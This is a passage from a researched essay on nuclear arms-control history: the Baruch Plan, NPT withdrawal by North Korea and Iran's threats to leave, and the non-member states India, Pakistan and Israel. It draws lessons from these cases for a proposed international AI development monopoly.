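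The Soviet position on inspection softened in the autumn. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow in October that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to archive documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could decide by majority vote in appropriate cases.

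He still refused to give up the veto over punishments. In his view, the American proposal contradicted the Charter, which made the unanimity of the great powers the basis of the Council's work. He also wanted an immediate convention banning the bomb, while the Americans wanted the ban and the controls in a single treaty.

On 30 December the commission approved this first report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) called the result a triumph for the American plan. But the report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the Council never adopted the plan.

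### States that refused to join

Neither American plan contains a policy towards holdouts. The consultants wanted the Authority to control uranium wherever it lay in useful quantities and to have access to any region for its surveys, which assumes that every country with uranium would agree. They considered a state that joined in bad faith, but described no trade restrictions or penalties for one that stayed outside. Baruch's penalties were for states that broke agreements they had made.

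A draft that Baruch submitted on 5 December, which Gromyko sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), partly addresses the problem of holdout states. Under the draft, the control system would take effect only after every UN member whose participation was necessary for its success had ratified the treaty. The draft did not name these states, but the Soviet Union was surely among them. If one of them refused to ratify, the Authority would not come into existence, so that state could not be a holdout from it. Baruch could propose to remove the Soviet veto over punishment, but the Soviet Union could still prevent the treaty from taking effect by declining to ratify it.

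This condition would have protected the United States from giving up its bombs while the Soviet Union remained free to build some, but it would not have stopped the Soviet programme, which Stalin had turned into a crash effort in August 1945. The consultants had written that the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and Acheson's committee seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could build a bomb within five. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, less than four years after they wrote this. Members of an AI monopoly would have to make similar guesses about how quickly an outsider could break out, and might be wrong by as much.

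The 1949 Soviet test shows that the United States could not keep its monopoly by refusing to share, as the consultants had predicted when they argued for giving it up. It does not show that international ownership would have failed, because the Authority was never created and the Soviet programme violated no treaty. For the same reason, nobody knows whether a geographic balance of plants would have deterred a seizure.

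### Why the plan failed

In October 1946, Molotov condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, adds that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. These complaints had some basis. The Soviet Union had few allies in the commission, as the December vote showed, and the American consultants themselves had told Washington that the United States would keep its advantage throughout the transition.

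Stalin may have been unwilling to accept any plan that denied him a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain of this, and that Stalin also understood that Truman would not give up American weapons. The Soviet programme is firmer evidence than this late recollection, since Stalin had begun it ten months before Baruch spoke. Historians writing for OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, blame both governments. The United States was reducing its conventional forces, feared Soviet troops in Europe and would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls, while the Soviet Union would not give up its veto.

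A harsher view is that the Americans wrote their terms to be refused, so that they could keep the bomb and blame Moscow. Truman did refuse to give up American weapons without guarantees against a Soviet bomb. The Americans also had early signs of trouble. Time reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic" on the day of Baruch's speech. Baruch still kept the clause and pressed for a vote in December, when the Soviet position on inspection had only recently begun to change.

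This does not prove that he wanted a refusal. His worry about delay was reasonable, and the ban on vetoes would have exposed his own country to punishment. The record fits at least as well with the view that his government wanted an agreement but would accept almost no risk to get one.

The order of the steps gave Stalin little reason to sign, though softer terms might not have changed his mind. The consultants put control of raw materials first, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. It would then have waited years for the plants that would have balanced American power and given it a route to a bomb if the agreement collapsed. A state that trails in AI would face the same order if the leading state kept its own models until a monopoly's controls were working. Like Stalin, it could refuse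 and try to catch up.

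## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause: North Korea and Iran

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 leaves uranium mines, reactors and enrichment plants in national hands and relies on promises and inspection, the approach that the American consultants had rejected in 1946. Any member can leave on three months' notice, and the treaty has no rule about what a departing member must give up. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2026, after two rounds of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, members of its parliament proposed that the country leave too.

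### What members give and get

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the text provided by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition, and they promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are inspections and record-keeping by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm that the member does not divert nuclear material to weapons.

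In return, members without nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Sharing the technology is risky because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A member may lawfully build such a plant, and can therefore greatly shorten its breakout time without breaking the treaty. MAGIC would avoid part of this risk by keeping its most advanced research from most members.

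India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so the withdrawal clause has never mattered to them.

### Who judges the reasons for leaving

Article X(1) gives each member, "in exercising its national sovereignty", the right to withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, so a quarrel over trade would not count. The member must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of the events.

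Much of the legal argument depends on the meaning of the words "if it decides". Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, takes them to mean that the departing state makes the decision for itself, whether or not its fears are justified. He adds that customary law may require the state to decide in good faith, but the treaty has no procedure for testing that.

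Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), an American and a Soviet negotiator of the treaty, take a stricter view in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. They argue that because a state must send its reasons to the Security Council, the Council and the other parties may judge whether those reasons are adequate. The United States helped to write this requirement but told a conference in 2005 that withdrawal was a "sovereign right", which Bunn and Timerbaev consider inconsistent with its position during the negotiations.

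These readings conflict less than they seem to. Other states may judge a withdrawing state's reasons, but Article X gives their judgement no effect. The Security Council can act on a withdrawal because the UN Charter lets it respond to threats to the peace, and it would have that power even if the NPT did not mention the Council. The clause therefore gives the Council information and three months to act on it, though any of the five permanent members can veto action.

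### A clause written with a holdout in mind

The wording of Article X comes from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev trace it to a British and American draft of 1962, which would have let a party leave if another party broke the ban or if a non-party's tests threatened its security. The drafters were thinking of China, which they did not expect to join and which tested a bomb in 1964. The American negotiators also needed a withdrawal clause to win the Senate's consent, since some senators might insist on a right to resume testing if China began.

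Gromyko, who had answered Baruch in 1946 and was now Soviet foreign minister, preferred a more general right. He thought any state could drop obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he wanted to avoid any hint that the clause was about China. The negotiators compromised on "extraordinary events" and dropped a British and American proposal for a conference of the parties to assess the situation. Finke's scenario for leaving an AI agreement, in which an outsider begins to catch up, resembles the grounds for withdrawal that the British and Americans had first wanted to spell out.

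When American and Soviet drafters reused the clause for the NPT, they added requirements that a departing state give its reasons and notify the Security Council. Egypt had argued that withdrawal should depend on a breach of the treaty or on another state supplying nuclear weapons, rather than on a state's absolute discretion. Brazil wanted more grounds for withdrawal but got little support. It also asked why the Council should be involved in withdrawal. The Soviet delegate replied that the Council was responsible for international peace and should hear the reasons directly from the departing state.

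Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the negotiators wanted to inhibit withdrawal. That seems right, but the negotiators did so by requiring a departing state to explain itself in public, and they gave no one the power to refuse the withdrawal.

### North Korea's first notice

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985. According to a justification by its state news agency, KCNA (2003), the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of supplying nuclear technology. New members had to conclude a safeguards agreement within about 18 months, but North Korea took until 1992 and blamed the American nuclear weapons in South Korea for the delay.

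The inspectors soon found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium, a bomb material, than it had reported. They asked to see two more sites, which North Korea said were military bases. After the IAEA's board supported the inspectors, North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It cited Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and what it called the inspectors' lack of impartiality.

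Russia, Britain and the United States, the three governments that keep the treaty's official records, immediately questioned whether these reasons amounted to extraordinary events related to the treaty. Their statement, which Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar (1993) passed on in *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*, also recalled that they had given North Korea assurances about nuclear weapons. The Security Council did little more because, as Bunn and Timerbaev recount, China would agree only to a call for North Korea to admit the inspectors, and North Korea refused.

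American and North Korean diplomats then negotiated directly. On 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States promised not to use or threaten force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. North Korea later claimed a "unique status", in which it had neither left the treaty nor fully returned to it. It argued that it therefore had to give inspectors only enough access to continue their monitoring, rather than accept full inspections.

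The dispute over plutonium continued until the Agreed Framework of October 1994, in which North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor complex at Yongbyon. In return, a US-led consortium would build light-water reactors in North Korea by 2003. Such reactors are harder to use for weapons. In the meantime, the United States would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea would accept full inspections only after a significant part of the new reactors had arrived.

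North Korea gained direct talks with the United States by giving a notice of withdrawal that never took effect, and the notice also helped it get an offer of reactors and fuel. A poor state may gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving, so the members of an AI monopoly should expect some states to give notice in order to get better terms.

### The claim that one day remained

The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002. The United States announced in October that North Korea had admitted to secretly enriching uranium, and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea complained that builders had only prepared the site for the promised reactors. On 27 December it ordered the inspectors out, and they left four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

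On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced "an automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal from the treaty, in a declaration reproduced in KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003). It reasoned that all but one day of the three-month notice period had passed in 1993 before it suspended its notice, so the withdrawal would take effect on 11 January. The declaration blamed American hostility, including President Bush's description of the country as part of an "axis of evil", and denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons.

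North Korea also declared itself free of inspection. The text of its safeguards agreement gave it a basis for this because, as Kirgis points out, the agreement was to remain in force only while North Korea was a party to the NPT. By leaving, a member could free itself from inspections as well as its treaty commitments, and keep everything that had been under inspection.

North Korea had a working reactor, a plutonium separation plant and about 8,000 spent fuel rods. In March 2003, former Clinton administration officials estimated that the rods held enough plutonium for five or six weapons, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). They feared that North Korea was moving the rods out of reach of inspectors and air strikes. North Korea therefore achieved practical exit within weeks, well before there was agreement on whether its formal exit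 had taken effect.

On 12 February the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council sent the report to a group of experts. It met again on 9 April, one day short of three months after the January declaration, and its members expressed concern. China, backed by Russia, had already blocked an American-led attempt to issue public criticism, because both governments wanted the United States to negotiate with North Korea directly. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003) records that North Korea's ambassador had also warned that his government would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

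The negotiators of 1968 wanted to give governments time to act before a withdrawal took effect. If the notice period is counted from January 2003, the Security Council had the full three months and could not agree on a statement. A longer notice period, such as the 12 months in the MIRI draft, would have helped only if China and Russia had changed their minds.

### Resolution 1718

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, luxury goods and supplies for its nuclear and missile programmes. The Council also demanded that North Korea retract its "announcement of withdrawal" and return to the NPT, and decided that the country must comply with the obligations of the treaty's parties.

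This wording leaves unclear whether North Korea is still a member of the treaty. If it could still retract its announcement, it might never have left, but if it had to return, it presumably had left. The Council did not have to settle the question, because under the Charter it can bind any UN member in response to a threat to the peace. North Korea therefore had the duties of a treaty member regardless of its status.

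Resolution 1718 is a partial precedent for the MIRI draft, under which a state that withdrew would remain subject to force if it resumed forbidden work. The precedent is not encouraging, because North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. The Security Council had imposed the sanctions when North Korea already had a weapon, so it was trying to make the country give up the weapon rather than prevent it from getting one.

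China and Russia opposed even a Security Council statement on North Korea in 2003 but supported sanctions in 2006, and the most obvious reason for the change is North Korea's nuclear test that year. Distant seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion, but a training run inside a data centre produces no comparable signal. If a council waited for equally clear evidence against a state that had left an AI monopoly, it might not act until the state was already using its new system.

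### Whether North Korea is still a member

Critics of the withdrawal object to both the reasons and the notice. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that neither of the reasons North Korea gave in 1993 qualified. Military exercises had taken place in South Korea many times without causing a withdrawal, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991. In their view, the alleged bias of inspectors was unrelated to the treaty's subject matter. North Korea had new grievances by 2003, but it relied on its 1993 notice, which did not include them.

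Kirgis is more sympathetic to the claim that North Korea has left the treaty, since Article X lets each state assess its own supreme interests. He agrees that North Korea did not give three months' notice in 2003. But he argues that, as the clause is worded, notice is a promise rather than a condition of withdrawal, so the short notice does not necessarily make the withdrawal invalid. He leaves open whether the withdrawal took effect at once or only after three months. If it took effect at once, a state that could show harm from the short notice would in theory be entitled to reparation from North Korea.

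The argument about notice is much weaker now than it was at the time. Even if the 1993 notice lapsed, North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, gave its reasons, and has not retracted the announcement. The objection to its reasons remains, but it is hard to sustain because the treaty lets a state withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. On the text alone, North Korea seems more likely to be outside the treaty than inside.

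The treaty's members have avoided saying whether North Korea has left. In February 2003, non-aligned governments only "noted" the withdrawal, after North Korea reportedly persuaded them to drop a request to reverse it. In April, the Japanese government said it saw no international consensus that North Korea had left. An IAEA official said that only the treaty's members could settle the question, and that they met once every five years. At a preparatory meeting later that spring, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself, to avoid either seating the country or removing it from the list of parties. Eight years after North Korea declared its withdrawal, the parties had still issued no statement on it, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011).

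The Security Council has demanded that North Korea reverse its withdrawal, but no UN body has ruled on whether the withdrawal was valid. Finke's claim that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate is therefore not quite accurate.

It suits the NPT's members to leave North Korea's status unsettled. If they declared it out, they would concede that a state can break the treaty, leave and be free of its obligations. If they declared it still in, they would have a member that openly builds nuclear weapons and that they cannot bring into compliance. The NPT can function with one state's membership in doubt, but those running an AI monopoly would have to decide quickly whether a departing state's data centres were still under the monopoly's control.

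### Proposals to make leaving harder

North Korea's departure prompted several governments to propose new rules before the treaty members' 2005 review conference. Bunn and Timerbaev describe the main ones. Japan and the European Union wanted states that withdrew to remain answerable for breaches they committed as members. Japan also wanted supplier countries to arrange for the return or neutralization of whatever they had supplied.

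The EU went further on equipment, proposing that everything a member had developed for peaceful purposes should stay under safeguards after withdrawal, including what the member had built itself. Under its proposal, imported facilities would be frozen, then dismantled or sent back. The United States called for the Security Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal, and a panel of former leaders appointed by the UN Secretary-General wanted immediate verification of whether the withdrawing state had complied with the treaty. Russia wanted political measures to increase the responsibility of states deciding to withdraw, without revising the treaty's text.

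The conference agreed on nothing of substance. Amending Article X would have been even harder. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board, and even then it binds only the states that ratify it. A group of members therefore cannot take away another member's right to leave, whereas the two governments on the Executive Council could do so under the MIRI draft.

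The Security Council took up some of the proposals in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009 at a meeting of heads of state and government.

| Proposal | Treatment in Resolution 1887 |
|---|---|
| Leavers answer for earlier breaches | The Council affirms it |
| Leavers return equipment they obtained as members | The Council encourages exporters to secure a right to demand its return |
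| Safeguards continue on imported equipment after withdrawal | The Council urges exporters to require it |
| The Council reviews every withdrawal | The Council undertakes to address any notice "without delay" |

Most of these provisions are weaker than they look. The rule on earlier breaches restates ordinary treaty law, since under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention a withdrawal does not cancel obligations that have already arisen. The Council promised to consider a withdrawal notice quickly but not to impose any penalty, and each permanent member can still veto one. The provisions on equipment recommend that exporters put conditions in their own contracts, so a withdrawing state is bound only if its suppliers insisted on them.

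Suppliers' rights to reclaim what they had supplied would also not have covered much of what mattered in North Korea, because the country built its own reactor and plutonium-separation plant. According to KCNA, it chose that type of reactor because it had its own uranium and graphite and could develop the design without foreign materials. Iran likewise makes its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so Russia's right to recover fuel from the power station it built at Bushehr would not remove Iran's main route to a bomb.

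The EU's broader proposal would have covered domestically built facilities, but it had no means of making a withdrawing state comply. MIRI's rule that a member must remove or destroy its chip clusters before it leaves also covers domestically made hardware, and has the same weakness. A rule limited to imports might work better for AI than it did for reactors, at least while few countries can make advanced chips, but it would do nothing about a member that had built a chip industry while it was in the treaty.

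### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has been a party to the treaty since it entered into force in 1970. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Together they struck nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, as Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports. Iran gave no notice of withdrawal before or after the strikes, but in July it suspended cooperation with the inspectors by law.

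By March 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again. On 28 March the Iranian lawmaker Malek Shariati said he and others had submitted an urgent bill to leave the NPT, repeal the law implementing Iran's 2015 nuclear deal and support a new agreement with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology. According to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026), parliament had not met since the strikes began, so the bill could not advance quickly.

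Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for the Iranian parliament's national security committee, argued that NPT membership had brought Iran no benefit and had not protected it "from attacks by nuclear powers". The treaty does not promise to defend its members, and its preamble only recalls the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. But his complaint also reflects the fact that two nuclear-armed states bombed nuclear sites where Iran had accepted inspections.

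In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in two decades. Twenty-three of the board's 35 members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iranian lawmakers submitted another bill to leave the treaty on 20 September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, adds that the bill needed the speaker's approval before parliament could debate it. Major General Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran still had no intention of building nuclear weapons but might leave the treaty in response to American and Israeli threats.

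The argument continued into November. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in Iran's society and government, although the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the moment. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV attributed the view in its headline, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), to a senior lawmaker. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of the national security committee, said that parliament would urgently pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

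Azizi described parliament's role as providing legal cover for a decision others would make. After eight months of bills, Iran's leaders had apparently still not decided. The bills may express a real wish to leave the treaty, but they also serve as a warning to the United States and the IAEA's board. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, the Security Council would have to take it up without delay under Resolution 1887, but Russia or China could veto any penalty.

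### Whether force keeps members in

Iran's behaviour is consistent with the view that force deters withdrawal. It is still in the treaty after two bombing campaigns, and giving three months' notice would give its enemies a date by which to attack again. A state without a finished weapon is especially vulnerable during that period, because it has announced its intention before it has a weapon to deter an attack. The 12-month notice period in the MIRI draft would expose such a state for longer.

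North Korea's first withdrawal does not clearly support the same view. North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal in June 1993, after talks in which the United States promised not to use force. Bunn and Timerbaev write that it pulled back the notice after William Perry, the American defence secretary, put the case for force to President Clinton in 1993 and former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea to say that it would negotiate. But Perry did not become defence secretary until February 1994, and Carter's visit took place that June. The threat of force in 1994 may have helped to bring about the Agreed Framework, though the offer of reactors and fuel presumably helped as well.

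In 2003, American threats neither stopped North Korea from restarting its reactor nor brought it back into the treaty. President Bush said that all options were on the table, and American bombers arrived in Guam in March. But the threat may not have been very credible, because South Korea's incoming president opposed even considering an attack that could provoke a war. The United States could attack Iran with less risk to an ally's capital than it could attack North Korea.

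Iran might also stay for other reasons. Russia and China opposed the September referral, and Iran would risk losing some of their support if it left a treaty they both belong to. A threat to leave is also useful only until Iran carries it out. The timing of the parliamentary debate does not settle the matter, since lawmakers called for withdrawal both during the bombing in March and in November, when another large attack looked less likely.

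The opposing view is that attacks on members weaken their reason to stay. North Korea's government made this argument after the United States invaded Iraq, an NPT member, in March 2003. It said that disarming through inspection "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it", and that only a strong military deterrent could prevent one. North Korea had announced its own withdrawal two months before the invasion, so the statement is better evidence of why it did not return than of why it left.

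Attacks on nuclear sites do not reliably drive members out of the treaty. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Both countries were members, and neither withdrew. But Iraq went on to run a secret weapons programme while remaining in the treaty, and Iran restricted inspections after the June 2025 attacks without leaving. An attacked state can keep its formal membership, with whatever diplomatic protection that offers, and hide more of its work. Inspectors would then report the loss of oversight long before any notice of withdrawal.

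An attack can have both effects at once, making it more dangerous to leave and less valuable to stay. Force is most likely to keep members in if they believe that compliance will protect them from it. Iran is an imperfect test of this, because the IAEA's board had found it in breach the day before Israel attacked. The MIRI draft would offer less of that assurance, because it provides for Protective Actions against members and non-members alike. If a government obeyed the rules but doubted that its rivals would believe it, staying in would give it little more protection than leaving, and it would have told those rivals where its chips were.

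## India, Pakistan and Israel: states that never joined

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts all three among the world's nine nuclear-armed states. The treaty has lasted more than fifty years without them. Its members have tried to deny the three states technology, imposed sanctions on them and, in India's case, agreed to trade on special terms.

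### Why they stayed out and what they built

India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The treaty let China keep its bombs because it had tested one before 1967, while India would have had to renounce nuclear weapons. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, also cited security reasons: China's rise, continued strains with Pakistan and the nuclear powers' failure to disarm.

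MAGIC would address part of India's complaint, since no state would keep its own frontier AI programme. But a government with little say over the consortium's laboratory might still think others had kept the technology for themselves.

India exploded its first nuclear device, which it called peaceful, on 18 May 1974. The United States had helped by training Indian scientists and supplying heavy water for CIRUS, a supposedly civilian research reactor that India used to make plutonium for weapons. India did not test again until 11 and 13 May 1998, when it exploded five devices.

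Pakistan's programme followed India's closely. In September 1974, four months after the Indian test, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist in the Netherlands, wrote to his prime minister to offer his services (Laufer, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, 2005). Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. It answered India's 1998 tests with six of its own on 28 and 30 May. This timing suggests that Pakistan stayed out mainly because India did, and that it would not have joined without India.

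Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though historians usually date its first ones to about 1967. Because it had not openly tested a device before the treaty's cut-off date, it would have to admit to its arsenal and dismantle it if it joined, which is probably reason enough to stay out.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not break it by building bombs. India now has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170, according to estimates in the National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026).

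### Supplier controls after 1974

Other governments could still refuse to sell India nuclear technology, even though they could not stop it from testing. In 1975 the United States set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules, and the group published its first guidelines in 1978. That year Congress barred significant nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept full-scope safeguards, which are inspections of all its nuclear material. Before then, a state outside the treaty could buy a reactor by opening only that reactor to inspectors.

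The suppliers were slow to agree on this stricter rule. American companies had built two power reactors at Tarapur in India, and the United States had guaranteed their fuel. When the American regulator refused an export licence, President Carter authorised two more shipments, and a Senate attempt to block them failed by two votes. American exports ended after 1980, but France took over the supply.

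The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not require full-scope safeguards until 1992, 18 years after India's test. China, which was not yet a member, then supplied fuel for the Tarapur reactors, as did Russia from 2001 to 2004. India therefore found other suppliers for reactors that the original supplier had tried to cut off.

Pakistan avoided the controls by buying parts instead of whole plants. Khan had worked for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company, and left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copies of centrifuge designs and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. American intelligence officials wanted to watch him and had twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him.

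Nobody can say how much these controls delayed either country. India waited 24 years between its tests, but Cronin (1998), in *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, describes the wait as a self-imposed moratorium. The wait is therefore weak evidence that a shortage of technology held India back.

### Sanctions after the 1998 tests

American sanctions on Pakistan depended on how much the United States needed its help. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 after learning of Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Pakistan became too useful to punish seriously. From 1985, American law allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush gave that certification until 1990, several years after Pakistan had produced enough uranium for a device.

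After the 1998 tests, American law required much broader sanctions on both countries. President Clinton ended most aid, arms sales and government credit, and the United States opposed loans to either country from international institutions. Several other trading partners also imposed sanctions.

The sanctions began to weaken within two months. In July 1998 Congress exempted agricultural credits because Pakistan was a large buyer of American wheat. In October it let the president waive many of the other economic restrictions for a year, and in 1999 it gave him permanent authority to waive them all. President George W. Bush lifted the last of the test-related sanctions on 22 September 2001, about three years and four months after Clinton imposed the first.

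Neither India nor Pakistan had given up its nuclear weapons. The United States urgently needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September and wanted to treat India equally, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bush administration officials had also been hinting for months that they wanted better relations with India. India's finance minister said that, apart from certain defence supplies, the sanctions "had no meaning" for the country's economy, according to the Arms Control Association.

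Sanctions on an AI holdout could weaken in the same way if members needed its market or military help. Three years of sanctions would also do little to deter a state that expected to keep a frontier system permanently. But sanctions might still work against a small economy that depended heavily on trade with members.

### What India got in 2008

In July 2005 Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would seek full civilian nuclear trade. India had to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors. Congress changed American law in 2006, the two governments agreed on a text in 2007, and the IAEA's board approved the inspection arrangements in August 2008.

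On 6 September the suppliers exempted India from their full-scope safeguards rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists the steps that India had "voluntarily taken". They left its weapons programme largely alone:

| Subject | What India accepted | What India kept |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Inspection of 14 out of 22, up from 6 | 8 uninspected reactors and the right to decide whether future ones are civilian |
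| Bomb material | Support for negotiating a treaty to end production | Its own production |
| Nuclear tests | Continued voluntary moratorium | No binding promise never to test |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | No transfers to states without the technology | Its own enrichment plants and most of its reprocessing plants, without inspection |
| Reporting to the IAEA | Information on its nuclear exports | Exemption from most of the IAEA's standard rules for finding undeclared work |

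In return, India could buy reactors, fuel and related equipment for its inspected plants from any willing government in the group. It soon signed agreements with France, Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others, and the French company AREVA supplied 300 tonnes of uranium. The suppliers also agreed to consult India about changes to their rules, though it would have no vote. American companies had made no such sales by mid-2012, partly because they feared liability for accidents under a new Indian law.

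Mukherjee (2008), then India's foreign minister, called the result a "clean waiver". The waiver does not directly mention future Indian tests (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008). Two days before the vote, a spokesman for India's ruling party had said the country was ready to test "a hundred times" if its interests required it. New Zealand declared that a test would void the exemption, but the suppliers would have to agree unanimously to stop trading. American law would still require the United States to stop its own exports after a test unless the president waived that rule.

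### Whether the waiver rewarded staying out

At conferences in 1995 and 2000, the treaty's members had supported the principle that outsiders should not receive the same nuclear help as members in good standing. The waiver gave India much of that help and let it keep its bombs. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom said that the waiver broke the treaty's rules and that the United States had put strong pressure on six governments that objected. The legal charge is harder to support than the political one, because the treaty requires safeguards on exported items but does not expressly forbid trade with outsiders.

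Critics also warned that importing uranium for its civilian reactors would let India save its own for bombs. Inspectors could check that imported material stayed in civilian plants, but they could not stop engineers from applying what they learned there to the military ones. India also gained the right to choose which of its plants inspectors may visit, a privilege that the NPT gives only to its five nuclear-weapon states.

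The Bush administration replied that decades of pressure had failed, that India had been relatively careful about exports, and that cooperation would bring it into the "nonproliferation mainstream". Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, welcomed inspections at more Indian plants. India placed eight more reactors under inspection, which it probably would not have done if the suppliers had kept insisting that it open all its nuclear facilities.

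Most of the other promises added little. India had already stopped testing and supported talks on bomb material, and its embassy described several of the commitments as existing policies. India voted with the United States to censure Iran at the IAEA in 2005 and 2006. But before the second vote, the American ambassador had publicly warned that Congress would reject the nuclear agreement if India did not side against Iran, so that vote may show the value of a deal still under negotiation more than that of a completed one.

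The waiver rewarded India, but few other states could expect the same treatment. India had waited 34 years after its first test, and it had a large market and an army that Washington wanted as a partner. Pakistan got no similar exemption, though China apparently agreed to build it two more reactors. No member has left the NPT to follow India's example. The waiver may have done more damage by making members less willing to accept new inspections or limits on their own nuclear technology.

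The members of an AI monopoly would face the same choice if a powerful outsider refused to close its programme. They could supply chips in return for inspecting some of its data centres, but they would learn nothing from this about the data centres they could not enter. Partial inspection was useful in India because the suppliers had stopped trying to disarm the country. The members of an AI monopoly could not accept a similar bargain without also accepting a second developer.

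### An outsider that sold to members

Pakistan's refusal to join also helped other countries build nuclear technology. In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering about twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan needed. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how he turned the network that had supplied Pakistan into one that sold nuclear technology for profit.

By 1995 Khan's network had reportedly shipped more than 2,000 centrifuge components and assemblies to Iran. Starting in 1997, Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and later a bomb design, for which it reportedly paid Khan over $100 million in total. The network is also suspected of supplying North Korea. Iran and Libya were both NPT members, so an outsider was helping states inside the treaty shorten their breakout time.

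Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president soon pardoned him. The government insisted Khan had acted alone. Laufer notes that military staff from Khan's laboratory travelled with him to North Korea, which suggests the government might have known, though the president denied it.

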